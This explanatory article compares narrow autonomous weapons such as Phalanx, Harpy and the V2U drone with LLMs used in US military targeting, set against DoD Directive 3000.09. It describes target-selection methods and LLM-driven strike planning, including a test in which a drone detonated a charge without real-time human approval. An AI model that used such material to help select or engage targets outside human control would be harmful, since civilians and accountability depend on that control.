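# Narrow autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI models in targeting: how they differ and what US doctrine covers

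## Weapons that fire and software that advises

Armed forces use two kinds of automation to attack targets. A narrow autonomous weapon finds and engages a fixed class of targets by itself, under conditions that people set beforehand. Since about 1980, navies have relied on one such weapon, the close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. The American Phalanx is an example. Other narrow autonomous weapons include loitering munitions, explosive drones that wait or search over an area before diving on a target. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for and attacks radars. A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can instruct to do many tasks without rebuilding it for each. The best-known type is the large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or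 piece of a word. Since 2024, militaries have used LLMs to summarise intelligence, rank targets and propose strikes for people to approve.

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012, before LLMs existed, and reissued it in January 2023. It is hard to judge whether a policy about weapons covers software that writes recommendations until it is clear where in an attack each kind of system is used.

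### The steps of an attack

American planners divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers usually call this sequence the kill chain. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

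The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines the steps for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means confirming its identity and location precisely enough for a strike. Sensors then track it, and if they lose it, the staff may have to return to fixing or finding. In the target step, the staff decide what effect they want, match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval. This step can take longer than any other. Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile and sending the order to the weapon's operator. Assessing means checking what the strike did and whether it needs repeating.

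A ship-defence gun, a loitering munition and an LLM take over different parts of this work.

| Step | Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Radar-hunting loitering munition | LLM in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects incoming objects by radar | Picks up radar signals in its search area | Sifts reports for possible targets |
| Fix | Computes position, course and speed | Matches the signal to a stored type and locates its source | Compares reports on what the object is and where |
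| Track | Follows the object by radar | Homes in on the signal | Very little; sensors and other software do this |
| Target | Applies preset threat criteria | Applies a preset list of signal types | Ranks targets and drafts the case for a strike |
| Engage | Fires | Dives and explodes | Nothing, unless other software links it to a weapon |
| Assess | Checks by radar whether to keep firing | Nothing; the explosion destroys it | Summarises damage reports |

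The gun runs through the whole sequence in seconds, which leaves no time for approval partway through. The crew approves in advance by switching the gun to automatic, and the people who launch a loitering munition do much the same when they set the search area and the type of radar it looks for. An LLM is used mainly in the target step, which is also where the Air Force puts the legal checks and the approval.

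### Three categories of weapon autonomy

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" without further operator input once it has been switched on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it needs no further input to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This category includes fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person picked. Many writers instead describe a human as "out of", "on" or "in" the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches those phrases to the autonomous, operator-supervised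 and semi-autonomous categories, respectively.

As the Congressional Research Service observes, these definitions rest on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the weapon's sophistication. None of them mentions machine learning or any other technique, so old technology can qualify as autonomous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out in *Beyond Targeting* that the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that function on. Both used expert systems, which are programs made of rules that specialists write.

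Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. On that wording, a munition that attacks any enemy radar it detects in an area is selecting from a general class, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes one such munition, the Harpy, as arguably autonomous. Just Security also gives a harder hypothetical case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one as members of the group that the commander selected. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*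 (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the wording may change.

### How a rule, a classifier and an LLM work

Any of these categories can contain very different software. The simplest is a hand-written rule. A programmer might specify that the gun may fire if an object is inside a set range, closing on the ship faster than a set speed, and on a course that will hit it. The rule turns a few measurements into a yes or no, and anyone with the code can trace that answer to the line that produced it. The rule may still be a bad one, since it would also let the gun fire at a friendly aircraft that met the conditions.

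A trained image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It combines them with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, in successive layers of arithmetic, and produces one score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tank", "lorry" and "bus". It commonly turns the scores z₁ to zₖ into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). To set the weights, engineers show the program many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce the errors. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the classifier has no lines of code to read that spell out how it tells a tank from a bus. The probabilities must add up to one, so the program divides them among tank, lorry and bus even when the picture shows a combine harvester, unless the designers have added some way to reject it.

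An LLM does something closely related. Its list of labels is a vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands of them or more, and its input is all the text so far. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

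P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model chooses each token from a fixed set, just as the classifier chooses among three vehicles. But tokens can combine into any sentence, so the model can produce outputs that no designer listed in advance, such as a grid reference, a summary of forty reports, or an argument that a building is a lawful target.

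The prompt is the text the model receives, including standing instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents. The model is general-purpose because changing the prompt changes its task. A tool is a separate program that the model can trigger. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads it, runs the database search or map query, and adds the result to the prompt. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, using the result of one action to choose the next, until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on an agent tool for targeting. An agent's possible actions depend largely on which tools its builders connect. A search tool lets it look things up, and the same mechanism could connect it to a tool that sends orders to a drone.

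### The objection that advice is not force

Many officers would reject the comparison because a Phalanx fires shells, whereas an LLM writes a paragraph that a person is free to ignore. Software that informs or recommends but does not itself release a weapon is usually called decision support. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose (*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*) that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Adm. Brad Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

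When a gun's software makes an error, the gun fires on it, while a model's bad advice does no harm until someone acts on it. Advice can also improve decisions. Retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it lacked analysts.

A person can approve only what appears on the screen. If the software leaves a target off the list, the approver may never consider it. If it describes a clinic as a command post, the approver starts from that description. When there are fewer munitions than targets, the software's ranking largely determines which are hit. The Department of Defense directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, which is complete before anyone fires, and counts "cuing potential targets to operators" among a weapon's engagement-related functions.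 Those definitions concern weapon systems, and whether they apply to separate software is a legal question, but they show that the Pentagon regards picking out a target as part of using force.

Speed adds to the problem. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the US military used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets in 96 hours during the fighting with Iran, as Task & Purpose confirmed. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes, but the average doesn't show how long people considered each target, since many staffs work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. The number of people involved has also fallen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, did work that took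 2,000 people in 2003. At the same volume, each person would be responsible for a hundred times as many targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

The same decision-support software that informs a decision can also help carry it out, though a person may still make the decision. The software that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe has six functions. It takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets those users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares a common picture among units, and connects directly to existing systems. Their examples of automation include writing target assignments and execution orders and sending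 them to the units concerned.

Developers have already connected general-purpose models to explosives. In February, Scout AI (2026), a company in California, released a video of its Fury system, which turns a commander's plain-language objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. A model with over 100 billion parameters receives the command and assigns jobs to models of about 10 billion parameters on the machines themselves, according to TechEBlog. Fury uses a vision-language-action model, a relative of the LLM that takes in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction and outputs commands for the robot, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*. In a test that TechSpot described, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched its drones, and one of them detonated a charge against an unarmed truck without any human intervention in real time.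 The company set up the target for its own demonstration, so the test is weak evidence of how Fury would perform in battle. It does show that a model is limited to advising only if people set the system up that way.

### Narrow and autonomous are separate properties

Debates about military AI often conflate generality with autonomy, though a system can have either without the other. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do without its makers rebuilding it. Autonomy is how much it does without a person intervening.

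Phalanx in automatic mode is narrow and autonomous. It can do almost nothing except shoot down things that approach the ship, and it does so without a person approving each engagement. A fire-and-forget missile is just as narrow, but it is semi-autonomous because a person selects its target. A chatbot that ranks targets for an officer is not autonomous, and it is general because the same model could also write a supply plan. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news aggregator, a US defence official has disclosed that the Pentagon may use chatbots to rank targets, with people vetting the results.

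Fury comes closest to the remaining combination, general and autonomous, though it is less general than a chatbot because its job is to run vehicles and drones. The directive's categories fit such systems awkwardly. A Just Security article describes it as unclear where AI agents that plan and execute several steps would fall, and suggests that in future the autonomy may lie more in the network connecting many weapons than in any single weapon. If the commander's instruction in the Fury test singled out that one truck, an operator had selected the target, and the directive's wording would arguably make the whole arrangement semi-autonomous, even though software handled everything between the instruction and the explosion.

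## How close-in guns and loitering munitions choose targets

A Phalanx gun picks its targets by how they move, a Harpy loitering munition by the radio signals they give off, and some newer drones by how they look to a camera. These tests differ mainly in how many harmless objects could pass them. More could pass a test based on appearance than one based on movement, because many civilian lorries look like military ones, while hardly anything civilian flies straight at a warship at missile speed.

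### From radar echo to gunfire

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a swivelling mount with its own radars and computer. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), it is an inner layer of defence against threats that have got past the fleet's other weapons.

The search antenna turns 90 times a minute, according to NavWeaps, a specialist site on naval guns, so it passes over each bearing every two-thirds of a second. Waves, rain and coastlines also reflect its pulses, often far more strongly than a missile does. *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx*, by Rzemien and Roulette, explains that the radar picks out the missile by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object moves towards or away from the antenna. The change equals 2vf/c, where v is the object's speed towards the radar, f is the radar's frequency and c is the speed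 of light. At 15 gigahertz, in the band Phalanx uses, a missile approaching at 300 metres a second shifts the echo by 30,000 hertz, and a wave moving at 5 metres a second shifts it by 500. An echo's strength is a much poorer guide to its source. Rzemien and Roulette note that the power of an aircraft's echo can vary more than a hundredfold when the aircraft turns a few degrees.

At about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), the Phalanx software joins successive detections into a track and calculates the object's course and speed. According to NavWeaps, the software then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. Phalanx ignores outbound objects. The operator can adjust both speed limits by hand.

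All of these tests check only how a target moves. Phalanx does not read identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio reply by which military aircraft show that they are friendly, so a friendly jet flying at the ship within the speed limits could pass every test. The crew has to keep such aircraft clear of the gun or leave its automatic mode off.

The software ranks the objects that pass, up to six at a time. At about 5 miles, a separate tracking radar locks on to the most urgent one. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, shooting up to 4,500 rounds a minute.

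Phalanx fires its rounds at 1,113 metres a second. Even without air resistance, a round fired at a missile 3.7 km away and closing at 300 metres a second takes about 2.6 seconds to meet it, and the gun fires nearly 200 more rounds in that time. A tiny aiming error would make them all miss, so Phalanx tracks its own rounds as well as the missile. The radar measures the gap between the stream of rounds and the missile's path, and the computer moves the gun to close that gap, a method called closed-loop spotting. The gun is also designed to scatter its rounds to make up for the aiming errors that remain, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

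Phalanx keeps firing until the object disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops firing.

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer does everything, including firing the gun. In manual mode, it does everything up to displaying "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun. A manual override lets the operator break off an engagement. In a further mode, standby, the gun does not engage. Under the directive, the gun's category depends on its mode. Automatic mode with an override is operator-supervised autonomy, while manual mode is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon.

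The training text describes a similar choice in the Ship Self-Defense System, software that connects a ship's radars, guns, missiles and decoys. A crew can have it recommend when to engage or let it fire the weapons. The system also uses IFF signals, which makes up for one of the gun's limitations. The Navy let crews choose between advice and automatic firing long before any headquarters used a language model.

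### Why the operator supervises

In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired at it over the Red Sea. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon) reported that this was the gun's first use in that conflict and that the missile came within about a mile of the ship. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second. The Navy's training text mentions anti-ship missiles that fly at Mach 2 or more, and Mach 2 is about 680 metres a second near the sea's surface. If the NavWeaps distances are all in nautical miles, dividing them by these speeds gives the time left at each stage.

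| Distance from the ship | What happens | Time to impact at 1,100 km/h | Time to impact at Mach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 km (10 nautical miles) | Software starts a track | 61 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 9.3 km (5 nautical miles) | Tracking radar locks on | 30 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3.7 km (2 nautical miles) | Gun opens fire | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1.6 km (1 mile) | Distance at which Gravely's gun stopped the missile | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

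At the slower speed, the first shot comes 48 seconds after the first track, which fits the training text's figure of less than a minute from detection to engagement. The tracking radar locks on only 18 seconds before that shot.

Suppose the gun is in manual mode, "recommend fire" appears when each missile is 3.7 km away, and the operator takes five seconds to check the display and fire. The slower missile is then 2.2 km away, and the gun still has about seven seconds to hit it. The Mach 2 missile is 300 metres away, which is the minimum range that the National Research Council gives for Phalanx. The Council rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 metres. Waiting for approval therefore reduces the ship's protection against the slower missile and removes nearly all of it against the Mach 2 missile. If several missiles arrive together, each approval also delays the next.

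Forty-eight seconds can be plenty of time for a veto if the crew know something that the radar cannot detect, such as that a helicopter is due back from that direction. Otherwise, an operator looking at the track has little to go on except the course and speed that the software has already tested. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the Navy, describes these weapons as designed for responses that "exceed human reaction times". The crew's most important decision comes earlier, when they judge from the traffic around the ship whether to switch the gun to automatic.

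Slower targets leave time for someone to look at them. A speedboat doing 40 knots needs three minutes to cover the last two nautical miles. The current version of the system, Block 1B, has an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones, and General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems (2024), which makes the gun, also lists surface mines among its targets. *Last line of defense*, from the system's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators can visually track and identify targets before engaging them.

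The US Army has a land version of the Phalanx called C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar), mounted on a trailer with a generator and a control station. The Army first sent it to Iraq in the summer of 2005 to protect bases. Picking targets by their motion suits this job too, since few harmless objects fly like a mortar bomb. The Navy's solid metal rounds fall into the sea if they miss. Over a base or a city they would land on people, so the Army uses rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out, according to NavWeaps.

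### A list of signals and a search area

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy the radars that guide air-defence missiles. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) compiles public information on it and 23 other loitering munitions. The Harpy weighs about 114 kg, launches from a canister on a lorry, and carries an explosive warhead and a radio receiver, called a seeker, but no camera.

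Before launch, the Harpy's crew gives it an area to search and the radio frequencies to search for. Types of radar differ in frequency, and generally also in the length and spacing of their pulses, so a stored list of these values, often called a library, can distinguish one type from another. The Harpy flies itself to the area and circles there, comparing the signals it receives with the stored values. If one matches, it homes in on the source and dives. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises a vertical angle of attack. If the radar shuts down during the attack, the Harpy returns to circling. Operators can program a newer version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen place if it never finds its primary target.

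The weapon can dive on a radar without anyone's approval, and IAI calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". The stored list of radar types still limits its targets tightly, because a bus or a house does not transmit like an air-defence radar, and the people who fill the list can leave out the types used at civilian airports. But the seeker detects only radio signals, so it responds the same way to a radar in an empty field as to one beside a block of flats. The people who choose the search area have to allow for that in advance.

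A Harpy's crew may have to judge the target area many hours before the weapon attacks. According to Watts and Bode, the Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours and has a range of 200 km, so a crew that launches it in the morning may have to predict what an area out of its sight will be like in the afternoon. A Phalanx crew, by contrast, has to judge the water around its own ship for the next minute or so, and can override the gun.

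*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) says it was uncertain whether any armed force had used weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. IAI's brochure advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no cases.

### Munitions with an operator

IAI's Harop has the same range and endurance as the Harpy, but it carries cameras and a two-way data link. It too flies by itself to a waiting area. An operator then steers it towards the target area, watches the video and selects a target, and the Harop tracks that target and dives on it. The operator can call off the attack. Some analysts quoted by Watts and Bode say the Harop can also home in on radars without human intervention, though IAI presents it as a weapon with a person in the loop.

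Because an operator replaces the radar library, a Harop can attack anything the operator can see, including the many targets that do not transmit and that a Harpy therefore cannot attack. Azerbaijan used Harops against air defences in its 2020 war with Armenia. In 2016, an Armenian defence ministry spokesman said that a Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. A radar-seeking weapon would not have selected the bus as a target. Whether a Harop hits the right target depends on the operator's judgement and the quality of the picture.

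The American Switchblade, a much smaller munition that soldiers can carry, works similarly. A soldier watches its video on a control station and picks the target. Most of the munitions that Bode and Watts studied are sold as having an operator who authorises the strike and can call it off. But the hardware does not ensure that an operator keeps this control. An article from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2023), quotes Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the Switchblade's maker AeroVironment, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

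The Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and a camera. In the accounts that Watts and Bode collected, it could attack radars by itself, while an operator guided it against targets that do not transmit. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search for and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", without that distinction. This suggests that IAI now sees automatic attack on whatever the camera shows as a selling point, though a brochure is weak evidence of how buyers use a weapon.

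### Target recognition by camera

A weapon that depends on a video link to its operator is vulnerable to jamming. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reports that Ukraine turned to machine vision because its drones kept losing their signal before they reached the target. In the simplest form, a person chooses the target and the drone stores an image of it and locks on, so it can follow a moving vehicle after the link fails.

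Russia's V2U loitering munition may choose its own targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence directorate as saying that the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, as saying that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

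The V2U carries a good camera, a small computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, and a 128-gigabyte drive. Ukrainian intelligence believes the software compares the view below with stored images of the ground, which would let the drone navigate where satellite signals are jammed. A pilot can also fly the drone by hand through its mobile-phone modem.

Such a drone would choose targets with a trained image classifier. Its designers would set a score threshold, for instance allowing the drone to attack if the score for "military vehicle" exceeds 0.9. With a lower threshold, the drone would miss fewer military vehicles but hit more civilian ones. An engineer can write down exactly which signals match an entry in the Harpy's library, but can't write down exactly which pictures the classifier will score as military vehicles.

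This matters more for some targets than for others. Calibre Defence argues that recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers is quite achievable because they look so unlike anything else near a front line. But Russian and Ukrainian troops often travel in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to tell apart from other traffic unless its camera captured uniformed soldiers getting in.

Even a fairly accurate classifier makes a large share of its identifications in error when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone flies over 200 vehicles, 10 of them military, and its software flags 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 military vehicles and 9 or 10 civilian ones, so about half of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

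Beskrestnov reported a case in May 2025 in which seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. By his account, the drones detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, circled, and dived. Long War Journal offers two explanations if the drones found these targets themselves. The software may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets, or its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as valid targets because soldiers use them. A pilot may also have chosen the targets over the modem. One observer's account, from one side of the war, is not enough to determine which of these happened.

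Other evidence also gives reason for caution about the V2U. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people to do so. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly concluded that Ukraine's systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Recovered wrecks show that the V2U has enough computing power to recognise objects in flight, but they reveal less about whether its operators usually let the software choose targets.

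### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) started the dispute over whether a drone like this has already hunted people by itself. It describes fighting in March 2020, when forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. One of the weapons it names is the Kargu-2, a 7 kg drone with four rotors, cameras and a small warhead, made by the Turkish company STM.

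The argument depends on the panel's wording, which appears in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel wrote that retreating troops and convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The "or" leaves unclear which weapon did what, and "remotely engaged" could well describe a drone with a pilot. The panel also wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. That description also fits a drone that flies to stored coordinates and explodes, and analysts cited by Watts and Bode say the Kargu-2 can work this way. But the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" implies that the drone searches for something. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, points out that the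 panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM rejected the story. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Guleryuz, said in June 2021 that the company used its autonomous technology mostly for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that it could not launch fully autonomous attacks. This denial is narrower than it first appears, because telling a person from an animal or a vehicle is a large part of selecting a target. The remaining question is whether the software may act on that classification.

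STM's earlier advertising also counts against the denial. Watts and Bode found that before the UN report the company had offered the Kargu-2 with "both autonomous and manual modes", and that a 2018 promotional video showed its software identifying a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then attacked. After the report, STM dropped those claims and began to stress human control. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy when buyers want it and to play it down after a scandal, so neither version deserves much trust. The Kargu-2 probably had some ability to recognise targets by 2020, but the public evidence does not establish that anyone in Libya let it use that ability to attack.

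### What bounds each weapon

Every one of these weapons turns some input into an attack within limits that people or physics have set.

| Weapon | What goes in | What decides | What comes out | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Radar echoes | Written tests of range, heading and speed | Bursts of 20 mm rounds | The waters around the ship; stops that keep it from hitting its own ship; 1,550 rounds, or about 21 seconds of fire; the override |
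| C-RAM, the land version | Radar echoes | Tests of the object's flight | Self-destroying 20 mm rounds | The surroundings of the base; ammunition; the burning time of the tracer |
| Harpy | Radio signals | A match with a stored emission | One dive | Signal library; search area; 200 km; nine hours |
| Harop | Video | An operator | One dive, which the operator can call off | The operator's judgement; the data link; 200 km; nine hours |
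| Switchblade | Video | An operator | One dive | The operator's judgement; the data link; battery life |
| V2U | Video | Trained image recognition, by Ukrainian accounts, or a pilot | One dive with a 2.9 kg warhead | What the software learned from its training pictures; about 60 km and one hour |
| Kargu-2 | Video | An operator, by STM's account; possibly software in Libya | One dive | 5 km, or 10 km with an extra antenna; 30 minutes |

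The electric version of the V2U cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Beskrestnov has also estimated a range of 80 km, and there are reports of a petrol version that can fly at least 100 km.

The Kargu-2 is one of the most tightly limited weapons in the table in distance and time. Its basic range is 5 km, slightly less than the 5.5 km a Phalanx round can travel. But within that range in a Libyan town, its image recognition has to sort thousands of people and vehicles, whereas the sea around a warship contains few things that the Phalanx's motion test could confuse with a missile.

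A strict limit on targets, area or flight time can partly make up for a loose limit on the others. The Harpy's nine-hour search is tolerable only because its library is narrow, and a weapon with a looser test would need a smaller area or a shorter flight to be equally safe. Bode and Watts want states to control the area and duration of such searches and to ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions. A ban would remove the loosest test in the table, but it would leave jammed drones with only stored coordinates, which don't help them hit a tank that has moved. Tighter areas would restrict armies less and still make a large difference, because a V2U searching a stretch of front that civilians have left would mostly hit wrecks and decoys by mistake, while one searching over Velykyi Burluk could hit people at a market.

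## How language models are used in targeting

Before launching a Harpy, its crew limits what the weapon can attack by loading a list of signals and setting a search area. An LLM used in a headquarters has no such limits of its own, and its effect on targeting depends on the platform people connect it to. The main platform in the US armed forces is the Maven Smart System (MSS).

The Maven Smart System (MSS) grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The project first used AI to analyse drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main industry partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes MSS from the wider Maven programme, which also produces the image-recognition models whose results appear in MSS.

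Use of the Maven Smart System (MSS) has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025 and, according to a Pentagon official, more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users therefore doubled about every seven months. In October the Marine Corps widened its access (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Many of these users probably never plan a strike, since the Pentagon's AI chief said MSS has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

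### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher parks beside a warehouse at the edge of a village. This example is invented, but public demonstrations and the Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed show roughly how staff using MSS would handle it.

The platform first has to combine the data. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources that matter for targeting include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents, often in incompatible formats. Ordinary software converts them and puts them on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time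 collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

A drone then films the warehouse, and an image-recognition model searches the video. If the model scores the lorry high enough as a "missile launcher", it draws a yellow box around the lorry on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. Without such models, analysts would not see most of the images collected. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view one day of the company's images.

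The yellow box shows the analyst what the object probably is and where it is, but not what it is doing there. The analyst can now ask an LLM a question in plain English, such as whether launchers have stopped at this warehouse before. The LLM turns the question into a database request, perhaps for every launcher detected within two kilometres in the past 30 days. Ordinary software runs the search, and the LLM writes an answer from the results, such as that a launcher has come here on four nights and left before dawn each time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that LLMs can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

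Batir also said that LLMs can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. For the launcher, an LLM might suggest hitting it now, following it to find where the enemy stores the others, or waiting until it is on an open road away from the village. But the LLM may be working entirely from the labels on the yellow boxes. If the lorry labelled as a launcher is really a mobile crane, the LLM could give a fluent account of a launcher's habits based on the crane's movements.

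If the staff prefer to strike now, MSS proposes and ranks the weapons they could use. The Pentagon's demonstrations show users comparing the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose a rocket battery needs eight minutes to prepare and hit the warehouse. A fighter 150 km away, flying at 900 km/h, would need ten minutes to arrive, and a drone 60 km away, flying at 300 km/h, would need twelve. Ranked by time, the battery comes first and the drone last. If the staff want to look at the launcher again just before firing, the drone should come first, because it can circle for hours. Arithmetic is enough for this step, although Palantir may use a more elaborate method.

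People still have to approve the strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes how staff usually divide the work on planned targets. The intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places forces must not strike, such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target to a munition, a lawyer advises, and the commander decides. The planning staff turn the targets into a war plan, which the operations staff break down into orders for aircraft up to two days ahead. Software has long helped with parts of this process, such as estimating blast effects and likely civilian harm. Striking a launcher that may leave in 20 minutes requires a much shorter version of the same process.

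Once the commander approves, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the drone's camera. The staff then judge whether the launcher was destroyed or needs another strike.

| Step | What happens to the launcher | Kind of software | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Video and earlier reports reach one map | Ordinary software | Choose and connect the sources |
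| Detect | A yellow box appears around the lorry | Image recognition | Confirm or correct the label |
| Interpret | An answer about earlier visits; three draft plans | LLM, with ordinary software running the searches | Ask the questions and check the answers |
| Match a weapon | A ranked list of battery, fighter and drone | Probably ordinary software | Pick one |
| Approve | Estimates of blast and civilian harm | Ordinary software | Advise on the law; decide |
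| Strike | An order goes to the chosen unit | Ordinary software | Give the order and fire |
| Assess | The drone films the wreck | Image recognition can help; an LLM can summarise reports | Decide whether to strike again |

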